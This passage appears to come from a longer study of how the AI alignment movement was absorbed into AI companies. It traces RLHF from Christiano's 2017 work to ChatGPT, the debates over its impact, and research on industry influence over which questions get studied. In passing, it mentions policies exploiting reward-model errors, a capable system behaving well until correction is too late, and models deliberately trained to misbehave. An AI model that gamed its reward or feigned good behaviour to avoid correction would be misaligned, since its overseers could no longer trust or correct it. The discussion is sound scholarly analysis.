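Many researchers who worried about advanced AI took their research into the companies building it, and some helped found those companies. Most of Denmark's turbine builders, by contrast, never worked for the utilities whose grid they wanted to supply. One of the researchers' methods was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Its best-known developer meant it as a first step towards supervising machines more capable than their supervisors. In 2022 OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and people in the movement still disagree about whether this advanced safety or mainly helped the industry.

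### The early movement

In the 2000s, very few people studied what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making a highly capable AI system do what its makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and started the online forum LessWrong in 2009. He argued that people could not correct a machine much more intelligent than themselves once it was pursuing the wrong goal, so somebody had to solve the problem beforehand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought similar arguments to a wider audience with his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Alignment was then an example of undone science, since companies and universities funded work on making AI more capable, but almost none funded work on controlling it.

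Many members of the movement hoped that AI would cure diseases and end poverty, and they did not oppose it the way anti-nuclear campaigners opposed reactors. MIRI planned for years to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with its own small team, according to a comment on *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, a post by Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI. Ngo's sequel, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), sums up the community's plan as advancing alignment faster than "capabilities", meaning the general abilities of AI systems. The plan therefore depended on telling the two kinds of research apart.

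From about 2016, part of the movement became more practical. Paul Christiano, who had written on LessWrong since 2010, argued that advanced AI might well come from scaling up existing methods, so researchers could start to study alignment in the systems they already had. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper led by Dario Amodei, listed safety problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could work on. Its six authors included John Schulman, who had just co-founded OpenAI; Christiano, who would soon lead alignment research there; and Amodei and Chris Olah, who would later co-found Anthropic.

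### Founders and recruits

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, had taken part in LessWrong's early discussions and given talks warning about the risk. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, much as General Mills had bought Cascadian Farm. According to Ngo, Legg later set up a safety team and a general AI team that some employees nicknamed the "danger team". Both teams had trouble recruiting because they took the prospect of general AI more seriously than their colleagues did.

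DeepMind employed safety researchers before it was willing to discuss their concerns. A former member of its communications and policy staff, replying to Ngo, recalls that around 2018 the company steered researchers away from questions about human extinction. Researchers were expected to dismiss such talk as unhelpful alarmism rooted in science fiction, then change the subject to health and climate. Changing this took months of internal lobbying. The commenter says the resistance came from middle managers, who didn't know enough about the technology, rather than from the top.

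Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit, partly out of concern about what a single powerful company might do with AI. Christiano joined full-time in 2017, with Amodei as his manager. In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which they presented as more focused on safety.

Organic farmers also founded companies, but the large firms that bought their brands had already been selling food for decades. OpenAI and Anthropic had no established chatbot industry to sell themselves to. They took money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and became leading firms themselves. Hess's sequence separates advocates from the corporations that redesign the product, but in AI the same people often did both the advocacy and the redesign.

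Alignment researchers had several reasons to join AI companies. A company could give them access to the strongest models, which outsiders couldn't afford to train. Many hoped to influence decisions from the inside, and many believed that if they stayed away, someone less careful would do the work.

People who stayed out were at a disadvantage. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep much of its research private so as not to speed up AI. Jan Kulveit, who leads a small alignment group in Prague, describes a similar choice in his reply to Ngo. In early 2023 his group saw that language models would become more capable if they had somewhere to write out their reasoning and better software around them. The group published none of this and then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has since improved. Kulveit points out that people get no credit for steps they chose not to take. Companies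 didn't have to persuade every safety researcher to join, because those who joined were likely to end up with more money and a larger audience.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a reward signal scores the result, and the program adjusts to earn more reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but few tasks come with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table. A programmer could write a rough formula for a clean table, but the robot might then satisfy the formula without cleaning the table properly. The paper proposes learning the reward from people instead.

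1. The program, called the policy, acts. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
2. A second network, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
3. The policy trains to earn a high score from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

The reward model gives each clip a total score. If the scores are a and b, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Scores of 2 and 1 give about 73%, and equal scores give 50%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the likely winner. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, because even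 careful raters make mistakes.

The method was practical because it needed little human time. A policy may need thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to score. With a reward model scoring the policy's behavior in their place, people had to judge less than 1% of it. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues tried. With about an hour of feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a usable reward formula.

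The method has two weaknesses. A policy trained against a reward model will exploit the model's errors, so Christiano and colleagues kept collecting new comparisons as the policy's behaviour changed. The method also depends on the raters' judgement. People who can't do a backflip can still recognise a good one, but they may miss a hidden flaw in a long computer program.

The 2017 paper presents RLHF only as a way to communicate goals that are hard to specify. Christiano explained the larger purpose in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a defence of the work published in January 2023. He writes that he expected simple human feedback to fail eventually, because judging consequences is hard and a capable system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He was more interested in methods for overseeing systems that people cannot easily judge. In his own proposal, iterated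 amplification, a person breaks a hard question into parts and uses copies of the AI to answer them. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, proposed training AI assistants to help people evaluate other AI systems.

All of these proposals need a model that can learn from a small amount of expensive human judgement. Most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to before 2017 thought this was impractical, so he set out to show that it worked.

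### From video games to ChatGPT

In mid-2017 Christiano and a colleague tried RLHF on a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text, but the results were too poor to pursue. Irving began a larger effort in 2018, which produced its first results in 2019. Christiano then led a follow-up on summarising text, and he says it reached the point where the method "seemed to be production-ready". Some of the team began to apply the method to OpenAI's products and eventually became a separate group. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike moved from DeepMind to take over his team.

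| Date | Company | Work | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Game players and simulated robots | Communicate goals that are hard to specify |
| September 2020 | OpenAI | Summaries | Write summaries that people prefer |
| December 2021 | Anthropic | A general language assistant | Make an assistant helpful, honest and harmless |
| December 2021 | OpenAI | WebGPT | Answer questions with the help of a web browser |
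| January 2022 | OpenAI | InstructGPT | Make GPT-3 follow users' instructions |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | A "helpful and harmless" assistant | Train an assistant with RLHF |
| September 2022 | DeepMind | Sparrow | Make a chatbot more helpful and safer |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT | Offer a chatbot to the public |

InstructGPT showed the commercial value of RLHF. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could continue almost any text but often ignored what a user had asked for. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scored the language model's answers during further training. Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to answers from the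 original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so in this comparison training on human judgements helped users more than making the model a hundred times larger.

Part of that advantage may come from how it was measured. Ngo quotes Beth Barnes, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, as saying that the model had probably learned the tastes of the people who judged it. OpenAI found similar preferences among labellers who had supplied no training data, which partly answers the objection. InstructGPT was also trained on the written answers before RLHF began, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

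Irving brought the research from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model in 2020 and then led the work on Sparrow. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said he had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but concluded that you "needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

A team under Schulman developed ChatGPT. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, reports that a colleague described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training, and the team removed its unreliable browsing. Two months after the release, UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users.

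In Hess's terms, incorporation was complete. The change is easy to miss because the procedure stayed almost the same. People still compared two outputs, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and a policy was trained against the reward model. But the work now served mainly to give customers answers they liked, which raters could usually judge well enough. Christiano had wanted to learn what to do when raters could not judge the answers. Ngo thinks that this next step "to a first approximation" never came, and he knows of only two serious attempts at it inside OpenAI, neither of which got far. That is probably too harsh on the field as a whole, since Anthropic has a team working on this kind of oversight. Ngo complains, though, that the company has mostly handed the judging to other AI systems without a principled way to check them.

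### Did "alignment" come to mean product work?

In his post, Ngo looks well beyond RLHF and argues that researchers at all three companies gradually broadened the word "alignment" to cover most of what a company would do to improve a product. He remembers Schulman explaining at OpenAI that WebGPT was an alignment project because a model that can look things up will be more honest. This argument was enough to attract several researchers who cared about safety. A commenter who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI says he thought the argument was poor and told his colleagues so at the time.

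The case for building larger models went through a similar change. Amodei, who led the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Under that argument, building a larger model contributed to safety research. Christiano had joined OpenAI for different reasons and says he did not support the scaling of GPT-2. Ngo still faults him for never publicly criticising the company while he worked there, because his reputation made the rest of its strategy more credible. Ngo adds that he and most of his colleagues did no better.

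Anthropic's first paper described its general assistant as an attempt to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo replies that no such assistant existed yet, so the company was inventing the product to have something to align. He also objects to the word "harmless". Many of the harms in Anthropic's early papers concerned offensive or biased language, and he regards preventing it as political censorship, though other readers may think it sensible. Either way, a company that sells a chatbot would have to worry about what the chatbot says to customers even without any theory of machines escaping human control.

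The dispute over alignment research is an object conflict like the one over clean buses. Everyone involved favours the research, but they disagree about which projects qualify. Organic farmers had a written standard to argue over, but alignment research has none, so a team can usually describe its own work as alignment.

One study examined many safety benchmarks, the standard tests of progress in the field, and found that scores on about half of them rose closely with a model's general ability. One of these benchmarks measured how well a model fits human preferences, which is what RLHF trains for. When a company's model scores higher on such a test, it may simply be more capable. This is good evidence that the "safety" label had widened, but it doesn't show why any particular person used it.

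Ngo thinks many researchers, including himself, talked themselves into work that brought them money, prestige and proximity to power. He says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. His evidence on who built what is strong, since he was there for much of it, but his claims about motives are mostly inference. He had also criticised Amodei for not holding back a paper on how models improve with scale. He withdrew the charge after commenters replied that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing it.

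Sam Marks, who leads the Anthropic team that works on overseeing capable systems, wrote the fullest reply. He doubts that the line between alignment and capabilities was ever real. He thinks researchers who avoid every question that might improve a product will do worse science, because they will skip the simple methods they need as baselines for complicated ones. For example, if debate seemed to work, someone who had never tried plain RLHF could not tell whether the debate had helped or the human judgements alone had produced the result.

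He also thinks progress on alignment was bound to help sell AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are failures to do what people want. This argument is persuasive for RLHF in particular. An assistant that ignores its instructions is a bad product and also a small example of the problem the movement worried about, so a solution to the larger problem should help at least somewhat with the smaller one.

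But the argument does not justify spending a safety researcher's time on faults that customers would force the company to fix, even if the company calls that work safety. Another commenter goes further, arguing that if companies will fix the visible problems anyway, safety work that is useful to them is by default worse than useless. A reply points out that a company may want to fix a visible problem that is not frightening enough for anyone to pause development until it is fixed.

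Marks accepts some of the criticism. He recognises that he has followed much the same policy as Christiano and Leike, and says he would change it if their work had made things worse. He also publishes less than he used to. Some of his results depend on confidential details of how Anthropic trains its models, and some would make other companies' models more valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues to release them. He gives the analogy of an engineer who improves the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes the army more effective. Ngo liked the analogy, and answered that if enough opponents of a war take such jobs, nobody can tell any longer who is trying to prevent the war.

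### The case for doing the work

Christiano wrote in 2023 that people should reject the vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and that each project needs its own argument. He defended some RLHF work because hard problems become easier to study once somebody has solved the basic ones. Few engineers will believe that RLHF fails in a particular way if nobody has built it or seen the failure. He also argued that the oversight methods he cared about use the same parts as RLHF, and that a community that refused to do any useful engineering would be badly placed to put its ideas into practice.

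The companies make a related but stronger argument, that safety researchers need the most capable models available. The history of RLHF gives this some support. Christiano's 2017 experiment failed on the weak language models of the time, but the method worked once the models improved. Irving remembers that his group struggled to make language models follow instructions until they decided to "just make the language models stronger".

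However, needing to study strong models is different from needing to build them first. In 2020 very few people outside a company could train or closely examine one, so in practice the two went together. The argument also has no natural end, because someone can always say that safety research requires the next, stronger model.

Christiano also argued that if safety researchers had kept AI weak by withholding useful methods, they would have created what the field calls an overhang. Money and computing power would have kept accumulating, and progress would have been more sudden once companies discovered the methods. Ngo objects that early work usually lets people do more later. He adds that defenders of the argument counted on the supply of chips to limit the pace, and that investment has since grown enormously. He cites a figure that AI accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first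 nine months of 2025. Marks agrees that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. One commenter still defends them, arguing that once AI reaches a dangerous level, it will improve more slowly if there are fewer chips to run it on.

Christiano's early critics saw some merit in the work. Yudkowsky praised the paper on summaries by Christiano's team, mainly because the researchers had predicted that a model would go wrong if they trained it too hard against the reward model, and had measured where that happened. Ngo said that learning this moved him a little towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that turned out badly, rather than a predictable mistake.

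### Would companies have done it anyway?

Christiano's argument holds only if companies would probably have adopted RLHF soon without him, since otherwise he is responsible for much of what followed. His early start must also have mattered, or the work did no good. Both can be true if a year's head start is worth more to safety research than to the AI industry. He made roughly this reply to a commenter who said that inevitable work must be neutral, arguing that in science and engineering the main effect anyone has is to make things happen sooner.

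Critics of Paul Christiano's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rely on the claims that RLHF mattered a lot to ChatGPT and that safety researchers were hard to replace. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued both points in the comments on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He complained that before ChatGPT some people had defended working on RLHF partly because it might not happen without them, while Christiano now defended it partly because it would have happened anyway. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to do it eventually.

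The evidence on whether RLHF made ChatGPT a success is mixed. Christiano claims that training on good written dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the public was mostly reacting to a free, convenient chat window and to how good language models had become before people noticed. He compared two of OpenAI's models from 2022, text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating good answers, and text-davinci-003, which was also trained with RLHF. The second was only modestly better, and other commenters noted that it might have had improvements besides RLHF.

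The InstructGPT study supports the critics somewhat more. Labellers preferred a model trained on written answers to plain GPT-3, and preferred a model also trained with RLHF to both. Habryka also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and became notorious in February 2023 for its hostile, erratic replies. He thought Microsoft had used the next best alternative to RLHF and got a product it could not sell. That would be strong evidence, but Habryka was an outsider guessing that Microsoft had not used RLHF.

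It is harder to say whether companies would have developed RLHF without the movement. Christiano and colleagues cite much earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings, some of it close to their own method, and claim mainly to have scaled it up. Other parts of ChatGPT, including the design of its underlying network, came from researchers with no particular connection to the movement. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it announced in 2021 and trained on people's ratings without reinforcement learning. LaMDA would probably have led to a public chatbot in time, though perhaps a worse one.

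Habryka answered that more than a year passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and no company focused purely on capabilities had built its own RLHF system. He left out Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. The same objection applies to DeepMind, where Irving led the work. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had recruited from the same small group of people, so the fact that all three adopted the method within a year is only weak evidence that it was inevitable. Christiano replied that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have done this or something equally good anyway. Habryka didn't accept the example, because Schulman was sympathetic to safety and might have listened if someone had warned him.

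Anthropic's early chatbot is a partial test of the belief that if one company holds back, somebody else will always go ahead. According to Amodei, Anthropic had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but did not release it, for fear of speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, which fits the belief. But Anthropic's founders had recently left OpenAI, where safety researchers had helped to build ChatGPT.

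Both sides have tried to quantify the damage. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT brought in the equivalent of $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano first found this implausible, but accepted it once he understood that Habryka was comparing it with a total of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that the ChatGPT release brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and that all his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 brought it forward by a few days. Habryka thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would speed up general AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. Neither had much data, and both were writing in early 2023, before anyone knew how much companies would spend.

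Researchers could compare the Danish and American wind programmes because different people ran them, but AI in the late 2010s offers no such comparison. Ngo concludes that nobody can reliably judge what would have happened otherwise, so he bases his case on the quality of the reasoning. Several commenters think this lets him avoid the main question. One writes that to discredit a whole approach, he has to say how much harm it did and weigh that against the benefits, such as current models that mostly don't cause havoc. Ngo believes much of that benefit came from luck.

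Marks says that when safety researchers stop working on improving products, companies can now often reassign people with no special interest in safety to do it. That makes the companies' side of the argument stronger than it was in 2017, when few people believed that training on human judgements would work. It also weakens the case for safety researchers to take such jobs. Marks thinks that some production work is still useful experience, but he advises people who want to improve the world against working to put their favourite AI company ahead. Irving, who has since left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote that safety work inside companies also speeds up AI, and that he found the arguments for doing it correct in many cases but "uneasy to live in day to day".

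## Who chooses the research questions after an industry takes an interest

The researchers who developed RLHF wanted to learn how people could supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge. The companies that adopted the method mostly pursued other questions. A field's agenda can change this way without anyone suppressing a question or falsifying a result. The agenda depends on who pays for research, who holds the data and equipment, who decides what to publish, and which topics lead to jobs. A movement seldom controls any of these.

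### The research organic farmers did not get

In 1997 Mark Lipson, a Californian organic farmer who worked for the Organic Farming Research Foundation, published *Searching for the "O-Word"*. He had searched the USDA's database of roughly 30,000 agricultural research projects for work on organic farming, and judged 34 of them strongly relevant, or about one in 900. When he also counted research that organic farmers could use but that nobody had designed for them, the total rose to about 300.

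Congress had passed the organic act seven years earlier, and sales were growing fast, but the firms entering the market had little reason to fill the gap. A pesticide company will pay for trials of a chemical it hopes to sell, but no company sells a crop rotation that keeps down weeds, and any farmer can copy one. The companies that bought organic brands left farming problems to the growers. Organic farmers therefore needed public research money more than conventional farmers did.

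Organic farming advocates won some federal research funding by lobbying. Congress created a grant programme for organic research in 2002 with about $3 million a year, and raised its funding to around $20 million a year after 2008 and $50 million by 2023. Mark Lipson, one of those advocates, joined the USDA in 2010 as an adviser on organic policy. But the programme stayed very small through years of rapid growth in organic sales.

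The Organic Farming Research Foundation estimates that organic farming still receives less than 2% of the U.S. Department of Agriculture's research spending. That is well below organic food's share of American food spending but above organic farming's share of farmland, so whether it is too little depends on the comparison. The foundation's case for more funding is stronger if one counts past and private research, since conventional farmers benefit from decades of public research and from research by seed and chemical companies.

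### How an agenda moves without fraud

A topic can be neglected without anyone opposing it, as organic research shows, but some industries have reasons to steer research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can do this even when every published result is true.

The simplest way for a company to shape research about itself is to publish selectively. Facebook's staff have published evidence that the platform helps people grieve, live longer and vote. They also published a study of a measure that reduced hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and his co-authors know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed. The company has fought hate speech since its early days and has presumably had failures, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

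The way researchers design a study can also favour one answer. When Meta's staff measured whether Facebook improved well-being, they accepted results that chance alone would produce up to 10% of the time. In a collaboration on the 2020 American election, researchers used the usual 5% limit and also corrected for the many outcomes they were testing. People who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only 1.5% of the time, but the corrected figure was 7.6%, so the researchers reported no significant effect. The correction is good practice, but the complaint is that Meta applied the strict rule to possible harms and a loose one to benefits.

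Twitter's researchers tested whether notes written by users slow the spread of misleading posts, and they measured sharing only after a note had appeared. The notes slowed the spread from that point on, but most of the sharing had already happened.

Companies can shift a field's research without interfering with the scientists they fund, an effect philosophers of science call industrial selection. Suppose ten scientists study why people share false stories, another ten study how a platform's ranking system spreads them, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then hires assistants for everyone in the first group, which doubles their output. The field now produces twenty papers a year about users and ten about the platform, and all thirty may be excellent. The better-funded scientists also win more prizes and train more students, so the imbalance can outlast the grants.

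### Social media researchers and their ties

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, tried to measure how involved companies had become in one field. They collected 295 articles on social media by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for years in which each author had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received research funding from one of them, or collaborated with their staff. They searched OpenAlex, a public database of research, and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, then confirmed every funding and employment tie by hand using another source.

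An article counted as tied to industry if at least one author had a link recent enough that the journal's rules asked for disclosure, which means within three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. By this measure, 49% of the articles had a tie (plausible range 43% to 55%), but a reader could have found one in only 20% of the articles. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

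Only 21% of authors had an industry tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. These authors were often leading figures in the field, and authors with six or more of the articles almost always had a tie. An academic editor with a recent tie handled 35% of the articles for which the editor was known. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer. This estimate is less certain because they assumed that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

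To see whether industry ties went with particular topics, the researchers grouped articles that cited the same earlier work, which produced five groups. Industry ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. They were unusually common in research on misinformation sharing, where a typical experiment examines why people pass on false headlines, and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm from a platform's own design. Misinformation sharing had nearly twice as many articles as platform dynamics, but about half as many citations per article.

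One would expect this difference if companies were steering attention from their products to their users, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say it doesn't prove that they were. Companies may have funded people who already studied users. Some of the difference may also come from practical needs, since a physicist can model how posts spread through a network without a company's help.

The definition of a tie is also broad. It includes having once written a paper with a Microsoft researcher, even if the paper had nothing to do with LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. But the search missed many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the editors. They have not released their data, because it would identify individuals, so other researchers would have to repeat the work to check it. Some of them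 disclose industry ties of their own. One worked on a project with a Meta grant in 2018, and Microsoft has funded a research centre that two of them belong to.

Better disclosure would at least let readers judge the research for themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, puts an asterisk beside any reference that a for-profit AI company published or that has a majority of authors from such companies. A paper with one company author out of three gets no asterisk, and neither does a university paper that a company paid for. A rule like that would not have revealed many of the industry ties in the social media literature.

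### What AI companies publish

AI companies do much of the research on their own products, so the question of influence is more direct. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model used titles and abstracts to class 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, and these were then sorted into eight topics. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among institutions according to how many of its authors worked at each.

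By this count, Google DeepMind produced 969 papers on generative AI and Microsoft 369, while Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic produced just over 60 each. But OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations and Anthropic's 131, compared with 22 for the universities' papers.

The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment, including methods such as RLHF, and on testing and evaluation, which mostly examines a model in the laboratory before release. Strauss and colleagues found that work on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with harm in use, such as "clinician", "phishing" and "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to flatter its user). Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched, so universities were neglecting the same subjects only slightly less.

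The topics differ in a more interesting way. The last column below is simple division.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 46% |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 32% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 27% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 24% |
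| Finance | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 13% |

Companies contributed most to research on faults that their customers notice. A lawyer whose model invents a court case will complain, but someone who receives a convincing phishing email has no contract with the company whose model wrote it. The numbers are small enough that a few papers would change the shares, but the order of the topics makes commercial sense.

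The counts have other weaknesses. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports companies publish with new models, even though these often discuss persuasion and bias. They did not collect papers from Meta's website. Their data also lack the main InstructGPT paper, whose 13,000 citations would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. The ranking of institutions depends partly on citations, though the conclusion about topics does not.

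Strauss and colleagues attribute the concentration on models before release to commercial incentives and to the philosophy of existential risk that many safety researchers brought with them, which treats the model itself as the source of danger. If they are right, this focus is partly a victory for the movement described in the previous section. It came at the expense of AI ethics researchers, who study discrimination and other harms of AI already in use, so one group's success can also be a cause of undone science in another field.

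An earlier count suggests that the alignment movement did not get everything it wanted either. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney and two colleagues sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found few or none on how several AI systems behave together, on designs that are safe from the start, or on "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. They expected companies to have little commercial incentive to study these topics. They were wrong about model organisms, at least at Anthropic, which has since published several prominent studies of them. Commercial incentives are evidently not the only influence on what a company's safety team studies.

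Company money also reaches researchers at universities. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied the funding acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, the median number of citations was 86 for company-funded papers, 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no stated funding.

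These medians are more reliable than the headline result, that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. Gnewuch and Ruas appear to have calculated those percentages by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers each have at least 570 citations. If a group doubled in size with the same spread of citations, its h-index would less than double, so its "share" of high-impact papers would fall. The method therefore favours the smallest group, which here is the company-funded one.

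Gnewuch and Ruas also found only a weak statistical link between funding and citations. The correlation was 0.133, so funding accounts for less than 2% of the variation, not the 13.3% they report. The study is decent evidence that company-funded papers get more attention, but not that the money caused it, since companies may pick researchers who would have been cited anyway and often supply widely cited software. Funding acknowledgements also miss some of the most influential work, because papers by a company's own staff may not list a funder. The data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

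### Do universities ask different questions?

If companies neglect harms in use, one might expect universities to study them instead. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for these harms in the 2022 to 2025 technical documents of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek, and in the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences.

The companies' documents discussed hate speech, discrimination and illegal content almost from the start, and gave more attention to weapons and cyberattacks in the last two years. They contained little about addiction to chatbots or about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. At the conferences, safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025, but only 10 of the roughly 18,000 papers in 2025 concerned threats to thinking or mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard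 found no conference papers on deskilling and two on addiction.

They suggest five reasons:

- Companies give priority to harms that the law already covers.
- Companies want products that people trust and feel comfortable using.
- A single offensive answer is easier to identify than a slow loss of skill.
- Researchers prefer problems on which they can publish quickly.
- Universities follow the companies' lead, which Chalkidis and Søgaard call academic research capture.

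They offer these explanations as informed opinion, and their counts cannot distinguish between them. Company staff write many of the papers at AI conferences, so the conferences do not reflect academic opinion alone. Psychologists who study dependence on chatbots mostly publish elsewhere. A harm that takes years to appear would be hard to study soon after ChatGPT's release, however the research was funded.

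Chalkidis and Søgaard found that bias remained a leading concern for companies, which seems to contradict Strauss and colleagues, but they probably counted different things. A company can test every new model for bias and report the score without publishing research on where bias comes from or whom it hurts.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a much larger sample of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including three devoted to ethics and society. A language model assigned each paper to one field. Safety grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from Silva's definitions of ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and of safety as research on controlling highly capable systems. Those definitions less easily explain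 why only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and none made it central.

Silva's figures also cover agent foundations, one of the movement's older subjects and the kind of work MIRI long favoured. This mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should behave accounted for six of the 34 safety papers in 2020 (17.6%) and about eight in 2025 (0.6%). Its share fell because the number of papers on other safety topics grew much faster. Much work on agent foundations also appears outside major conferences, and Silva's published totals do not separate companies from universities, so they cannot show who was responsible for the change.

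Researchers who want to study people instead of models face practical obstacles. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents in every discipline said they would value doing more research with human participants than they currently did. They rated obstacles from 0 to 4, and lack of time averaged highest at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Effects on their careers averaged only 0.9.

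Some studies cost far more than others. One interviewee dropped a planned study of how people's brains respond to AI, estimated to cost $300,000, after losing a grant. Another said that a paper based on computation alone costs less than $1,000. That difference can lead a doctoral student to choose the computational study without any company telling her to.

The interviews suggest that career concerns influence some junior researchers more than the survey average implies. Several had supervisors who discouraged human studies. One student described making the work they cared about look like an ordinary AI doctorate. Another, in a theoretical group, feared that colleagues would dismiss research with people as women's work.

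Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference and their own networks. About 71% of respondents worked at universities, and few worked at companies. Interview volunteers probably already liked human research. The survey is therefore much more informative about the obstacles facing people who want to do such work than about people who never considered it. Its technical researchers still valued human studies less than the social scientists did, and they collaborated least with other disciplines.

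### The safetywashing test

Counting papers by topic assumes that research labelled as safety is about safety. Richard Ren and colleagues, working with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, proposed a three-step test of this assumption in *Safetywashing* (2024), the benchmark study mentioned in the previous section. The title refers to presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

1. Give several dozen language models standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Combine the results into one capability score for each model, using the weighted average that captures as much as possible of the differences between models.
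2. Give the same models a safety benchmark.
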